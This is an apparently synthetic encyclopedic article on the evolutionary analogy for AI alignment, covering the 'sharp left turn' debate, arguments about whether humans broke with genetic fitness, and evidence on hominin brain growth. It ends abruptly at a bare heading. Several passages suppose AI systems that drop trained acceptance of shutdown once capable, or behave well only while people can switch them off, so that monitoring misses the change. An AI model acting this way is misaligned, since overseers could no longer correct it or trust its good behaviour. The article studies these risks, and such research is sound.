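# Did human culture suddenly separate behaviour from genetic fitness? The evolutionary analogy for AI alignment and its critics

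## The argument from human evolution to AI

The evolutionary analogy is an argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, the spread of genes, yet people today use contraception, eat calorie-free sweeteners and mostly give no thought to how many copies of their genes they leave behind. Some researchers see a warning here about AI systems, which also come out of a long process of trial and adjustment. An AI is called aligned when it pursues what its developers intend, and these researchers worry that a system could be aligned while it is weak but stop being so once it can reshape its surroundings. Critics dispute both this account of human history and the comparison with AI.

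### Selection, drives and culture

Natural selection needs inherited differences and competition. Individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and over generations those variants become common. Biologists measure success in this contest as inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism's genes spread relative to rival genes, counting the copies that reach the next generation through relatives it helps. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece about a quarter of her aunt's, so a woman who forgoes one child of her own and thereby enables her sister to raise two extra children roughly breaks even. (What exactly the measure covers is itself a matter of dispute.)

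Selection works on results, and it favoured proxy drives, which are inherited motives, such as hunger or sexual desire, that promoted fitness in past environments without having fitness as their object. It never gave any animal the goal of maximising fitness, because no animal had the concept. An ancestor who liked sweet things ate ripe fruit and had energy to spare for raising children, without needing to know about calories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), remarked in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), that nobody held an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century.

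That remark matters to the whole debate because "humans broke with fitness" can mean two things. It can mean that people do not want fitness as such, whatever their behaviour achieves (decoupling of motive), or that they act in ways that yield much lower fitness than other options open to them (decoupling of behaviour). Motive was never coupled to fitness, so only behaviour could have separated from it suddenly or late.

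Humans also inherit things by learning them. Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could discover alone, such as how to make a bow, leaven bread or do calculus. At some point, it made human collective ability grow far faster than genes were changing. That period is the cultural takeoff, and researchers disagree about when it began.

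### How a neural network learns

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The weights start out random, and the output is useless. Training then runs the network on an example, compares the output with a target and computes a single number, the loss, for how far off it was. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

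new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

A computer repeats this an enormous number of times. For chatbots, developers add rounds of training in which human approval, or a stand-in for it, replaces the fixed target. The corrections respond to outward behaviour and preserve whatever internal machinery happens to produce good behaviour, without anybody writing a goal into the network at any step.

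Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates two algorithms in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In an AI that plays Pac-Man, one algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while another edits that player so that its scores improve. Human history has the same two layers, a brain that chooses actions and natural selection that edits the brain's design. The editing layer is the outer process here, and the thing that then learns and acts, a brain or a trained model, is the inner learner. (Byrnes draws the distinction and still, as his title announces, rejects the usual analogy.)

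The training distribution is the range of situations that training covers. An ability or a motive generalises if it keeps working outside that range.

### The case as Soares and Yudkowsky made it

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2022 post, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will one day build an AI that generalises far enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It will probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. Soares predicts that at the same time the system's alignment will be "revealed to be shallow". Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of fitness, and they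 invented condoms. Soares used the name "sharp left turn" for the predicted point at which an AI's capabilities extend to many new domains but its alignment does not.

Soares thinks competence carries over to new tasks because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, so training on almost any of them pulls a system towards the same general competence. He compares this competence to a well into which systems slide. He sees no comparable pull towards the goal the developers intended, since a competent reasoner can serve any goal. Competence can also undo earlier training, because a system that understands that it achieves nothing after a shutdown has a reason to avoid one, whatever habits its trainers instilled. His example is an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its AIs in video games to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove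 them from play, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft unspoiled. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. When the systems later become generally capable, some of what they learned fails, including the habit of accepting shutdown. The story illustrates what Soares expects but is not evidence that he is right.

Yudkowsky described the asymmetry between ability and goals more exactly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting catastrophe. He argues that a false belief produces false predictions, and then "reality hits back", but a wrong goal goes uncorrected as long as it recommends the same actions as the right goal in every situation the learner meets during training. For example, an early human who thinks a poisonous berry is safe falls ill, whereas one who cares about sweetness and not about genes eats ripe fruit and raises healthy children. Nothing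 in the ancestral environment distinguishes wanting sweetness from wanting the benefits it brought. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to outer optimisation processes in general, including gradient descent and natural selection, and concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they generalise far.

The argument is strongest where corrections stop or come too slowly to matter. Natural selection would need many generations to respond to the condom, whereas an AI company might notice a misplaced goal and retrain the system the next day. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether there is an ongoing training signal, meaning feedback that keeps correcting a system after its abilities or surroundings have changed. Soares concedes in passing that people have a better chance than natural selection had because they can foresee trouble, but he does not think current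 proposals make good use of that advantage.

Neither account explains why the inner learner should end up in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes supplies an explanation in a later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Humans generate ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them, with no obvious limit. This process produced mathematics and nuclear weapons, as well as ice cream and hormonal birth control, options that nobody had in the ancestral environment. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that an agent's own inventions change the situations it faces. Other species do this in a small way, as when a burrowing animal slowly alters the soil it lives in. People's methods of finding things out worked as well in the new surroundings as in the old, but selection had never tested their drives on the new choices.

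### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated this argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The main example, as given in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is sucralose. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because it led people to energy-rich food, but once people controlled their food supply, they made sucralose, which satisfies the taste and provides no energy. Developers can likewise train an AI only on outward signs of helpfulness, such as human approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might secure those signs by other means, such as drugging people so that they express happiness. Or it might have picked up an odd preference best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

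One objection is that plenty of people do want children. *A lot of people want kids*, in the book's online supplement, responds that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to father thousands of children. It also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, protecting the child from every illness without changing its personality. The supplement predicts that parents would eventually be glad to accept, which would show that they are attached to their children but not to genes. This is a guess about a technology that does not exist, and it concerns motive, so it doesn't help date a change in behaviour.

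The book's chapter emphasises strangeness more than suddenness. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes, and attacks, a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares deny any simple, predictable relationship between what developers intend and what the AI gets trained to do, which motives form inside it, and how it acts on those motives once it has more power. That claim is compatible with a slow divergence. Soares comes closer to a claim about timing in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he describes a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them, which became large when technology improved.

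### Five premises

Neither author sets the argument out in numbered steps. Culture, which has to do much of the work in the historical story, appears in Soares's post mainly as an objection that he declines to answer. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. The cognitive ability of individual humans rose gradually.
2. Culture then raised the collective ability of humans quickly.
3. Human behaviour broke with genetic fitness.
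4. The break was abrupt, and the rise in ability caused it.
5. Machine learning shares the features of evolution that mattered in the human case.

Individual and collective ability need separate premises because the usual evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Soares says that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* put a sharp kink in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Humans did eventually cause that kink, but only when they built aircraft, and the builders had much the same brains as people who had never seen a wheel.

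The argument's evidence for a break in behaviour is contraception, the unpopularity of sperm donation and falling birth rates. Falling birth rates are part of the demographic transition, the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, which began in parts of Europe and spread worldwide.

The premise that behaviour separated from fitness abruptly makes claims about both timing and cause, and it could be right about the timing but wrong about the cause. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that the human takeoff lasted roughly 50,000 years and says that behaviour still served fitness when farming arrived about 40,000 years into it. He places the break later, during a fast burst of technology that included contraception. He attributes it to technology, more self-reflection and a stronger influence of culture on behaviour, all at about the same time. These are different mechanisms,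 and if birth rates fell chiefly because parents began copying neighbours with small families, greater ability would have contributed much less than the analogy requires.

The argument about machine learning rests on a single case, human evolution, which Yudkowsky openly calls "our one data point". In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares argue that evolution and machine learning both blindly adjust inner parameters until the required outward behaviour appears. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had causes specific to evolution.

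Not every conclusion needs all five premises. The worry that trained systems will end up with unintended goals needs only the premises that human behaviour separated from genetic fitness and that evolution resembles machine learning. The forecast that this will happen suddenly also needs the premise that the human separation was abrupt.

### A jump in ability, or a smooth climb

In Soares's own version, capability leaps forward and alignment fails along with it. In the version at issue here, which has drawn less attention, the underlying ability grows smoothly and only alignment fails abruptly. The standard definition allows both, since the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry describes capabilities that spread to many domains while earlier alignment properties fail to follow, without mentioning a leap. Byrnes, too, would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps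 a couple of years, and expects new options to unsettle an AI's motives however suddenly its competence arises.

A toy case shows how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. Suppose a person always chooses the available option with the strongest appeal, *P*, and each option yields some fitness, *F*. Before contraception, the most appealing option has *P* = 10 and leads to children. An invention then adds an option with *P* = 10.1, the same pleasure with less worry, and *F* = 0. The appeal of the best available option rises by one per cent, while the fitness of the chosen option falls to zero. New options can only raise the highest available *P*, often by very little, but they can lower the resulting *F* by any amount. Real people have several drives, including a wish for children, and whole populations do not switch overnight. The toy case therefore shows that ability can grow smoothly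 while fitness fails suddenly, but whether this happened in human history is an empirical question.

The difference between the versions matters in practice because a leap in capability is at least visible. Developers who saw test scores shoot up could halt the training run, restrict access or examine the model more closely, provided that they still had control of it. A smooth climb gives them no such cue, because each new model is a little better than the last, as expected, and one whose motives have diverged from its training looks like all the others on a chart of test scores. The chart may also track the wrong thing. Nobody could have predicted the contraceptive pill from a graph of brain sizes. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports Yudkowsky's related point that progress can look continuous in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot,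 even if it did not look that way at the time.

Alignment tests might not help either. Soares expects AI systems to score better and better on them before the turn, which would create a false sense of security. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this is little reason to think a cleverer chimpanzee would give up its hunger drive and eat for the sake of fitness. He and Yudkowsky also argue that slow progress in general would make little difference. In the book's online material, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, they compare the situation to enslaving young dragons, where the adults will roast you however fast they grow up. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons mature, and that a long middle period would give developers time to find and fix faults.

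Soares's theory is hard to test beforehand because it predicts that everything will look fine until things go wrong. He admits this, calling it an inconvenient property of his model that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Good behaviour from present systems is therefore only weak evidence against the theory and no evidence for it, so the argument relies on the human precedent more heavily than a single case can easily justify. Archaeologists, biologists and demographers can at least check that precedent.

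## What it means for humans to have departed from genetic fitness

Nobody can date a break between humans and genetic fitness without first deciding what would count as one. Writers in this debate judge by motive, behaviour or outcome (whether the species has multiplied), often without saying which. The same population can pass one test and fail another, and much of the disagreement arises because one side cites the eight billion people now alive while the other cites contraception.

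### Three tests applied to the same facts

A well-off couple who use contraception for twenty years and raise two children fail the motive test, because they never wanted copies of their genes. Their great-grandparents, who had nine children, fail it too, because they wanted sex, company and help on the farm instead. The couple also fail the test of behaviour, because they could have fed several more children, most of whom would have lived to have children themselves. Judged by outcome, nothing has gone wrong, because the human population kept growing while contraception spread.

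Sperm donation isolates behaviour better, because a donor passes on his genes without having to raise the children. In the comments on Soares's second post on the subject, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), a user called TekhneMakre pointed out that donors are even paid, as the 2025 book's supplement later did. Another commenter, Martin Randall, looked into how easy it is to become a donor. He found that banks accept between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that the rules on abstinence and regular visits make it harder to find a partner. Randall still counted the example as evidence, though weaker than it first looks. A made-up calculation suggests that it remains quite strong: if one applicant in twenty is accepted and a successful donor has ten children, applying yields half a child on average for some inconvenience, which would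 attract many applicants if men wanted fitness.

The behaviour test is weak because it depends on what "options" people have, and it can be unclear how good an option is. Ben Pace suggested in the same thread that a woman could have her eggs removed and arrange for other women to carry them, and guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that anyone who tried it would face public outrage and perhaps legal trouble, and that her children might be shunned, so the option is worse than it looks. Tekofsky also thought that parents who have few children and invest heavily in each may be pursuing fitness through quality. Rob Bensinger doubted this, and said a real fitness maximiser would at least be tempted to have many poor children if that produced more descendants. Tekofsky set out her side in an essay that she later marked *Deprecated*, after realising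 that she and Soares meant different things by "maximiser". She had used the word for anyone who makes the best attempt they can with the mind they have.

Adoption produces a different pattern of results across the tests. Parents who love an adopted child as their own are good evidence that parental love does not depend on shared genes, so adoption is strong evidence against fitness as a motive. Whether adopting reduces the parents' fitness depends on what they would otherwise have done. A fertile couple who adopt instead of having another baby reduce their fitness, whereas an infertile couple lose only the fitness they might have gained by putting the same effort into helping nieces and nephews. On a measure of the species' success, the child counts the same whoever raises it.

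The human population of eight billion shows that the species has reproduced successfully, but not what motivated people. It is also weak evidence about their behaviour, because a person can belong to a fast-growing species and still leave far fewer descendants than he could have. The technical definition of inclusive fitness accounts for this difference between the species' success and an individual's behaviour. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that the measure counts only the effects of an individual's own actions and leaves out whatever its particular neighbours happen to do for it, so each offspring counts only once. They defend this definition against "folk" inclusive fitness, which adds in the help an individual receives and which, they argue, does not by itself predict the direction of selection. The technical definition gives no extra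 credit for the luck of living among helpful people, as a test of behaviour requires.

### Cannell's case that humans are an alignment success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges alignment by outcome alone. People fear that AI will cause human extinction, which would score zero by human standards. Cannell reasons that the equivalent disaster for evolution would have been a species that became too clever to reproduce and died out. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. He gives no ape population figures, but a rough check supports the claim. One ten-thousandth of the human population of eight billion is 800,000, and conservationists usually estimate that every other living great ape species has fewer members than that, partly because humans have cleared the forests they live in.

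On this view, Soares commits a "naive engineer fallacy" by faulting one component of a design that works. Cannell thinks evolution built several overlapping safeguards into human psychology, and that individual failures are how evolution explores alternatives. He sees the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines as a sign of a real drive to have descendants. If the other safeguards began to fail too often, he adds, the genes of people who consciously want many descendants would become more common.

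Cannell also argues that if intelligence commonly wrecked reproduction, we should expect to find traces of clever species that had suddenly vanished, such as the ruins of elephant cities, but none have been found. A commenter answered that the lack of ruins fits just as well with intelligence being rare, or with the first intelligent species changing the world so much that no second one evolves. That seems right, since species that never became intelligent are not evidence of what intelligence usually does.

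Cannell put the argument more formally in a written dialogue with TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). There, *E* is the value of a state of the world measured by human genetic fitness, and *B* is its value measured by what human brains pursue. For about 10,000 years people have reshaped the world to increase *B*, and *E* has risen enormously. He concludes that any gap between *B* and *E* did little harm.

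The inference shows that pursuing *B* raised *E*. It does not compare the result with what equally capable people could have achieved by aiming at *E*. TekhneMakre added that technology gives people power, which is useful for nearly any purpose, and that a larger population came with that power. To learn what people want, one has to look at what they do once they have power to spare. Cannell objected that calling the population boom temporary assumes the catastrophe in dispute. He is right that a future collapse is not yet evidence, but people's present intentions are evidence, and TekhneMakre also relied on them.

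### How a gene can spread while its species shrinks

TekhneMakre's main objection was that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not large populations as such. A gene's share can rise even as the number of its carriers falls. TekhneMakre's example was a gene that slightly helps its carriers but slightly harms everybody, carriers included.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that carriers of A leave 1.1 times as many offspring as non-carriers, and that everyone's offspring are multiplied by (1 − 0.3*p*), where *p* is the fraction of the population that carries A. For simplicity, let each offspring have one parent and inherit its version of the gene, and let a population without A exactly replace itself. Then:

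offspring per non-carrier = 1 − 0.3*p*

offspring per carrier = 1.1 × (1 − 0.3*p*)

growth of the whole population = (1 + 0.1*p*) × (1 − 0.3*p*)

| Share carrying A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Population multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.70 (a lone mutant) | 0.77 |

The harm falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10 per cent every generation, whatever happens to the total population. Starting from 1 per cent, A reaches half the population after about 48 generations and 99 per cent after about 96. Once A passes roughly 30 per cent, carriers no longer replace themselves, so the number of copies of A falls each generation even though its share keeps rising. When everybody carries A, the population shrinks to 0.77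 of its size each generation, and after ten generations only about 7 per cent of it is left. Selection would still favour A, because a mutant born without it would have 0.70 offspring to its neighbours' 0.77.

TekhneMakre's gene B does the reverse. Suppose its carriers leave 0.9 times as many offspring as non-carriers, while everyone's offspring are multiplied by (1 + 0.3*q*), where *q* is B's frequency. A population of only B carriers would grow by 17 per cent per generation, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. But B dies out, because non-carriers get the same benefit and leave more offspring than carriers. If selection maximised the total number of gene copies, B would spread.

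TekhneMakre said that the example depends on a species having filled its niche, and that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while there is still room to grow. In this simple model, A wins whether or not there is room to grow, but the result does depend on the effects falling on everyone alike. B could spread if its benefits went mostly to relatives. Wild and West explain that selection favours an act that lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises a relative's by *b* whenever *c* is less than *rb*, where *r* is the relatedness between them. Here the beneficiaries are random members of the population, so *r* is zero.

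Biologists call this pattern evolutionary suicide. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution at the level of species and above, uses the term for cases where gains in the fitness of organisms drive their species extinct. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes that help to feed all their neighbours. Within a single large, isolated population, a microbe that invests less in enzymes always has the advantage, so cooperation erodes until the population dies out. Most of the evidence that evolutionary suicide can happen comes from models like this one. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that empirical researchers have given the subject little attention, so it is much less clear how often it happens in nature.

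Cannell replied that species replicate too, not just genes, so a gene like A can fail at the level of species, and that organisms have defences against DNA that copies itself at its host's expense. TekhneMakre did not think that selection between species was strong enough to matter here, and held that nearly all selection that builds complicated things like brains happens within a gene pool. Biologists mostly agree with TekhneMakre on this. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on why some single-celled parasites kill themselves, explains that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys whatever the group gains by cooperating.

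So the size of the human population cannot show that people have high genetic fitness, because the shares of rival versions of a gene add up to 100 per cent whether there are eight thousand people or eight billion. Cannell is left with the more modest claim that humans are not a failure by any sensible measure of their numbers, which is true but which Soares had not denied.

### What changed in the dialogue

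Cannell agreed that individuals vary widely and that some are not aligned with fitness at all, but he found this uninteresting because no process of selection could make every individual score well. He also said that his comparison is encouraging only if many AI systems share power, because large populations average out the peculiarities of their members. He said the analogy would break down, and the risk of catastrophe would clearly be high, if the first powerful system suddenly took over, as if one medieval person had acquired magic. He thinks such a takeover is unlikely, but it is close to the situation that Soares fears.

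TekhneMakre's position changed more, though not towards Cannell's. In the earlier comments, TekhneMakre had argued that humans were misaligned with evolution. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had concluded that humans have nothing to be misaligned with, because evolution has no utility function, in the sense of a ranking of possible futures that an agent tries to bring about. TekhneMakre then called a being "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it strongly for one thing and it now pursues another, and "values-misaligned" if an agent made it and it tramples on that agent's goals. In TekhneMakre's terms, humans are selection-misaligned with respect to their own evolutionary lineage, but they cannot be values-misaligned with evolution because evolution is not an agent. Cannell was unpersuaded and maintained that evolution does optimise, and that it optimises for fitness.

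The distinction weakens the analogy, because AI developers do have goals and fear that an AI will override them, whereas evolution had no goals for humans to override. Human history does offer a looser example, in which minds pursue something other than the criterion they were selected by. TekhneMakre considers that enough for the warning about AI. Byrnes, commenting on Cannell's post, thought it settled very little. He wrote that everyone agrees a trained system might not want what its training rewarded, and nearly everyone agrees that it might want it. They disagree about how likely it is to fail catastrophically, and Byrnes would not use evolution to estimate that, because he expects future AI to learn in a very different way. He did agree with Cannell that people today are far from failing catastrophically at genetic fitness.

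### Whether fitness was a target at all

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, proposes judging humanity by a much broader standard. She grants that people with modern wealth could raise families of fifty and do not. But natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including lasting ideas, tools that people can copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, humanity may do extremely well, because it has a fair chance of spreading to other stars.

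One commenter called Grace's idea "just group selectionism rephrased as 'existence'", and pointed out that selection readily favours individuals who are driving their own group extinct. Another objection seems more damaging to any reassurance the idea offers. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a being that survives and gathers resources, so intelligent beings will tend to persist whatever they care about. Applied to AI, Grace's argument would predict systems that are very good at existing, which would not comfort people worried about AI. There is also no fact about which broad target is right. As Byrnes noted under Cannell's post, history so far fits a reward for copies of DNA and a reward for copies in any medium equally well, but descendants who had uploaded themselves to computers would fail by the first standard and succeed by the second.

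In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala asks whether fitness was ever a target. He imagines a breeder with 100 moths who prefers pale ones. A single gene controls colour, and the population carries 120 copies of its pale version and 80 of its dark version. The breeder lets all of the palest moths reproduce, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest, and every moth that breeds passes on 100 copies. The 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. Those numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. It would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness, because whatever trait he bred for would have had the higher fitness.

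Sotala believes that wild populations work in the same way, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Soot from factories gave dark moths the advantage until the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while their rivals are vulnerable but wastes energy once all the survivors are immune. Somebody training an AI to classify pictures would keep the criterion fixed, so Sotala thinks the fair comparison is with specific traits that selection favoured, such as caring about one's children. People still care about their children. In his view, sex was never enough to produce a surviving child, since parents also had to want to keep the baby. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He thinks people today are weighing the same mixture of desires as always, in different circumstances.

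The best reply came from a commenter who accepted most of these facts but argued that moth colours in the wild don't change at random. When the surroundings change, the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths to survive and reproduce, whereas the breeder's pale moths have high fitness only because the breeder prefers them. The commenter also compared the shifting traits to tactics in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which may earn rewards early in training and stop working once opponents learn to counter them. Sotala objected that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout, while the bacteria are more like a player rewarded for winning and later for losing. But at every stage of their cycle, the bacteria that spread are those that out-reproduce the others, so the toxin does look more like a tactic than a goal.

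The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, which is that a drive keeps operating when its consequences change, whatever first made it useful, so a trained AI might not keep doing what its developers intended in a new setting. He rejects the strong version, that human behaviour has moved so far from its origins that we should expect an AI to swerve catastrophically by default.

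Part of the trouble is that biologists use "fitness" in two ways. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on purpose in biology, distinguishes a measurable quantity that explains how traits spread from a goal that explains why an organism's parts work together. Sotala's objection applies to people who start with the quantity and then treat it as a goal. Biologists do find the idea of a goal useful when they apply it carefully. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) report that most biologists interested in design think natural selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximising inclusive fitness. An organism can fit this description without having any thought of fitness. Levin and Grafen defend the description as an approximation, and concede that other quantities accurately predict changes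 in gene frequency in a wider range of models.

### Whether any animal has ever wanted fitness

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares tries to settle whether people want genetic fitness by asking readers if they would accept two offers. The first would replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that found safe places with plenty of food more efficiently, and would make them just attractive enough to potential partners to cancel any disadvantage. Under the second, they would die now and their atoms would be rearranged into a being that spread their genes as effectively as those atoms could. Anyone who really wanted fitness would eagerly accept both.

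He separates this from a second, more controversial claim, that an AI which valued human good only the way humans value genetic fitness would produce a bad future. He argues that small mismatches in goals grow when a powerful agent pushes its goals to extremes. A commenter who posts as TurnTrout replied that this argument proves too much. He imagined a copy of himself who differed only in wanting $40 of coffee a month, and doubted that the two of them would become dangerously opposed if either gained great power. Some mismatches are worse than others, and the human case alone does not show which kind an AI would have.

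In the same discussion, Quintin Pope argued that humans lack this motive because evolution can change how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but cannot write values directly into an adult mind. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could never favour brains that became attached to it. Pope compared the task to landing a plane at a particular airport by only altering the shape of its fuselage before take-off. An AI will probably have a concept of human values during its training, so he thinks humans' failure to value genetic fitness is almost no evidence about AI. James Payor disagreed about the ancestors. He thought they did have some sense of how numerous their descendants were or how powerful their family was.

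In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024), Eli Tyre points out that status is an abstract idea whose outward signs differ between cultures, yet people pursue it for decades, through careers our ancestors could not have imagined. This suggests that selection can do more than attach desire to simple sensations like sweetness.

Tyre raised the best objection himself in a footnote, where he wondered whether he was drawing the target around the place where the arrow had landed. A later reviewer noted that learning that grooming is a mark of status among some primates gave him no new wish to be groomed, which suggests that "human status" may just be a name for whatever humans turned out to seek. Byrnes suggested that the brain finds it rewarding when other people feel good about you, and that learning extends this to new settings such as internet forums.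 This mechanism works for a few social feelings but could not be used for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness. Tyre later called his own post badly written and restated its claim more narrowly. Evolution did not succeed in aligning humans with fitness, but he no longer believes that this was because it can only instil desires for things close to the senses. Since a developer needs to choose the target in advance and nobody chose status, the example is less reassuring than the post's title suggests.

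Other animals are even less likely than humans to have wanted fitness. The title of Yudkowsky's essay on proxy drives, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), sums up the general view. According to a reader of Soares's post, researchers before the 1980s often modelled animals as though they were maximising inclusive fitness, but few thought animals actually made decisions that way. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the founders of evolutionary psychology, explicitly replaced this model with a set of specialised mechanisms that respond to food, mates, offspring and kin.

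Cannell is the main dissenter. In the comments under his post, he argues that creatures do desire reproductive fitness as far as their minds allow, and that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing it. Byrnes replied that the Sumerian's goal is closely related to genetic fitness but different, because it would still be met if his descendants thrived without DNA. Some people today may meet even the strict standard of wanting genetic fitness itself. TekhneMakre would count the most prolific sperm donors and a fertility doctor named Cline who broke the law, but regards such people as very rare. If anyone has ever met that standard, then, it has been a few people who lived after biologists had worked out the concept of fitness.

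Hence people did not stop wanting fitness when their behaviour moved away from it, although culture may have changed other desires, including how many children they hope for. The commenter who replied to Sotala compared this to a hypothetical AI that has always wanted to make tiny metallic squiggles. It pleases people while they can switch it off, and stops once they cannot. Its behaviour changes completely while its goal stays the same, so monitoring it for a change in values would not detect anything.

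## How fast human cognition and culture grew

People could act against their genetic fitness in new ways only once they had new abilities, so the timing of any break between behaviour and fitness depends on how those abilities grew. According to the evolutionary argument, individual cognition rose gradually and culture then raised collective ability quickly. Researchers can't test the intelligence of early humans directly, so they estimate brain size from the insides of skulls and work out how people made stone tools, which indicates how much the makers had learned from others.

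### The growth of the brain

Hominins are humans and all the extinct species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, somewhat smaller than those of living great apes. *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 millilitres late in the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase in about seven million years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus* around three million years ago, so brains grew by less than a third in the first four million years and more than tripled in the next three.

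Some palaeontologists think this growth came in steps, with each new species arriving with a bigger brain and then changing little. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested that idea on the braincases of 285 individuals. A fossil's age, body weight and species are often uncertain, so they made 1,000 versions of their data with different plausible values and used 1,000 possible family trees. Their model separated differences between species from differences within them. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. Across species, a later date did not predict a larger brain once the model allowed for body size, and the number of times a lineage had split made no difference.

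The trend within species also steepened. It was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, much steeper in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and steepest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues call the overall pattern gradual but accelerating. They think it fits a feedback loop in which larger brains favour richer culture or social life, which in turn favour larger brains.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reaches a similar result by comparing each hominin's brain size with the size predicted for its body by a model fitted to other species. A model with both a steady trend and an acceleration fitted best, although one with acceleration alone did almost as well. By contrast, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports long periods without growth, both in particular regions and across the whole Old World. The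 fossils may be too few to settle this. If 285 skulls were spread evenly over seven million years, there would be one about every 25,000 years, so a burst of growth lasting a few thousand years could easily fall between two of them and the growth would still look gradual.

Brain size is also an imprecise guide to cognitive ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until perhaps 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 millilitres. The brain's organisation matters as well as its size. Key (2026) reports in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* that the frontal lobes began to take on a more human form after 1.7 million years ago, and that features like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. A change in the brain's wiring might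 not leave any mark on the skull.

Culture also affects individual brains directly. Key describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to make Stone Age tools, and the connections between their parietal and frontal regions changed as they practised. So some of what looks like individual ability is a product of culture, and the first two premises of the argument are harder to separate than they seem.

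Growth in brain size and growth in culture are easier to tell apart over the past few tens of thousands of years. Average brain volume has fallen since the late Palaeolithic, while people have gone from making spears to launching satellites. Smaller brains are not necessarily worse, but growth in brain size cannot explain the most recent and most dramatic growth in what people can do together.

### Stone tools and the Middle Pleistocene

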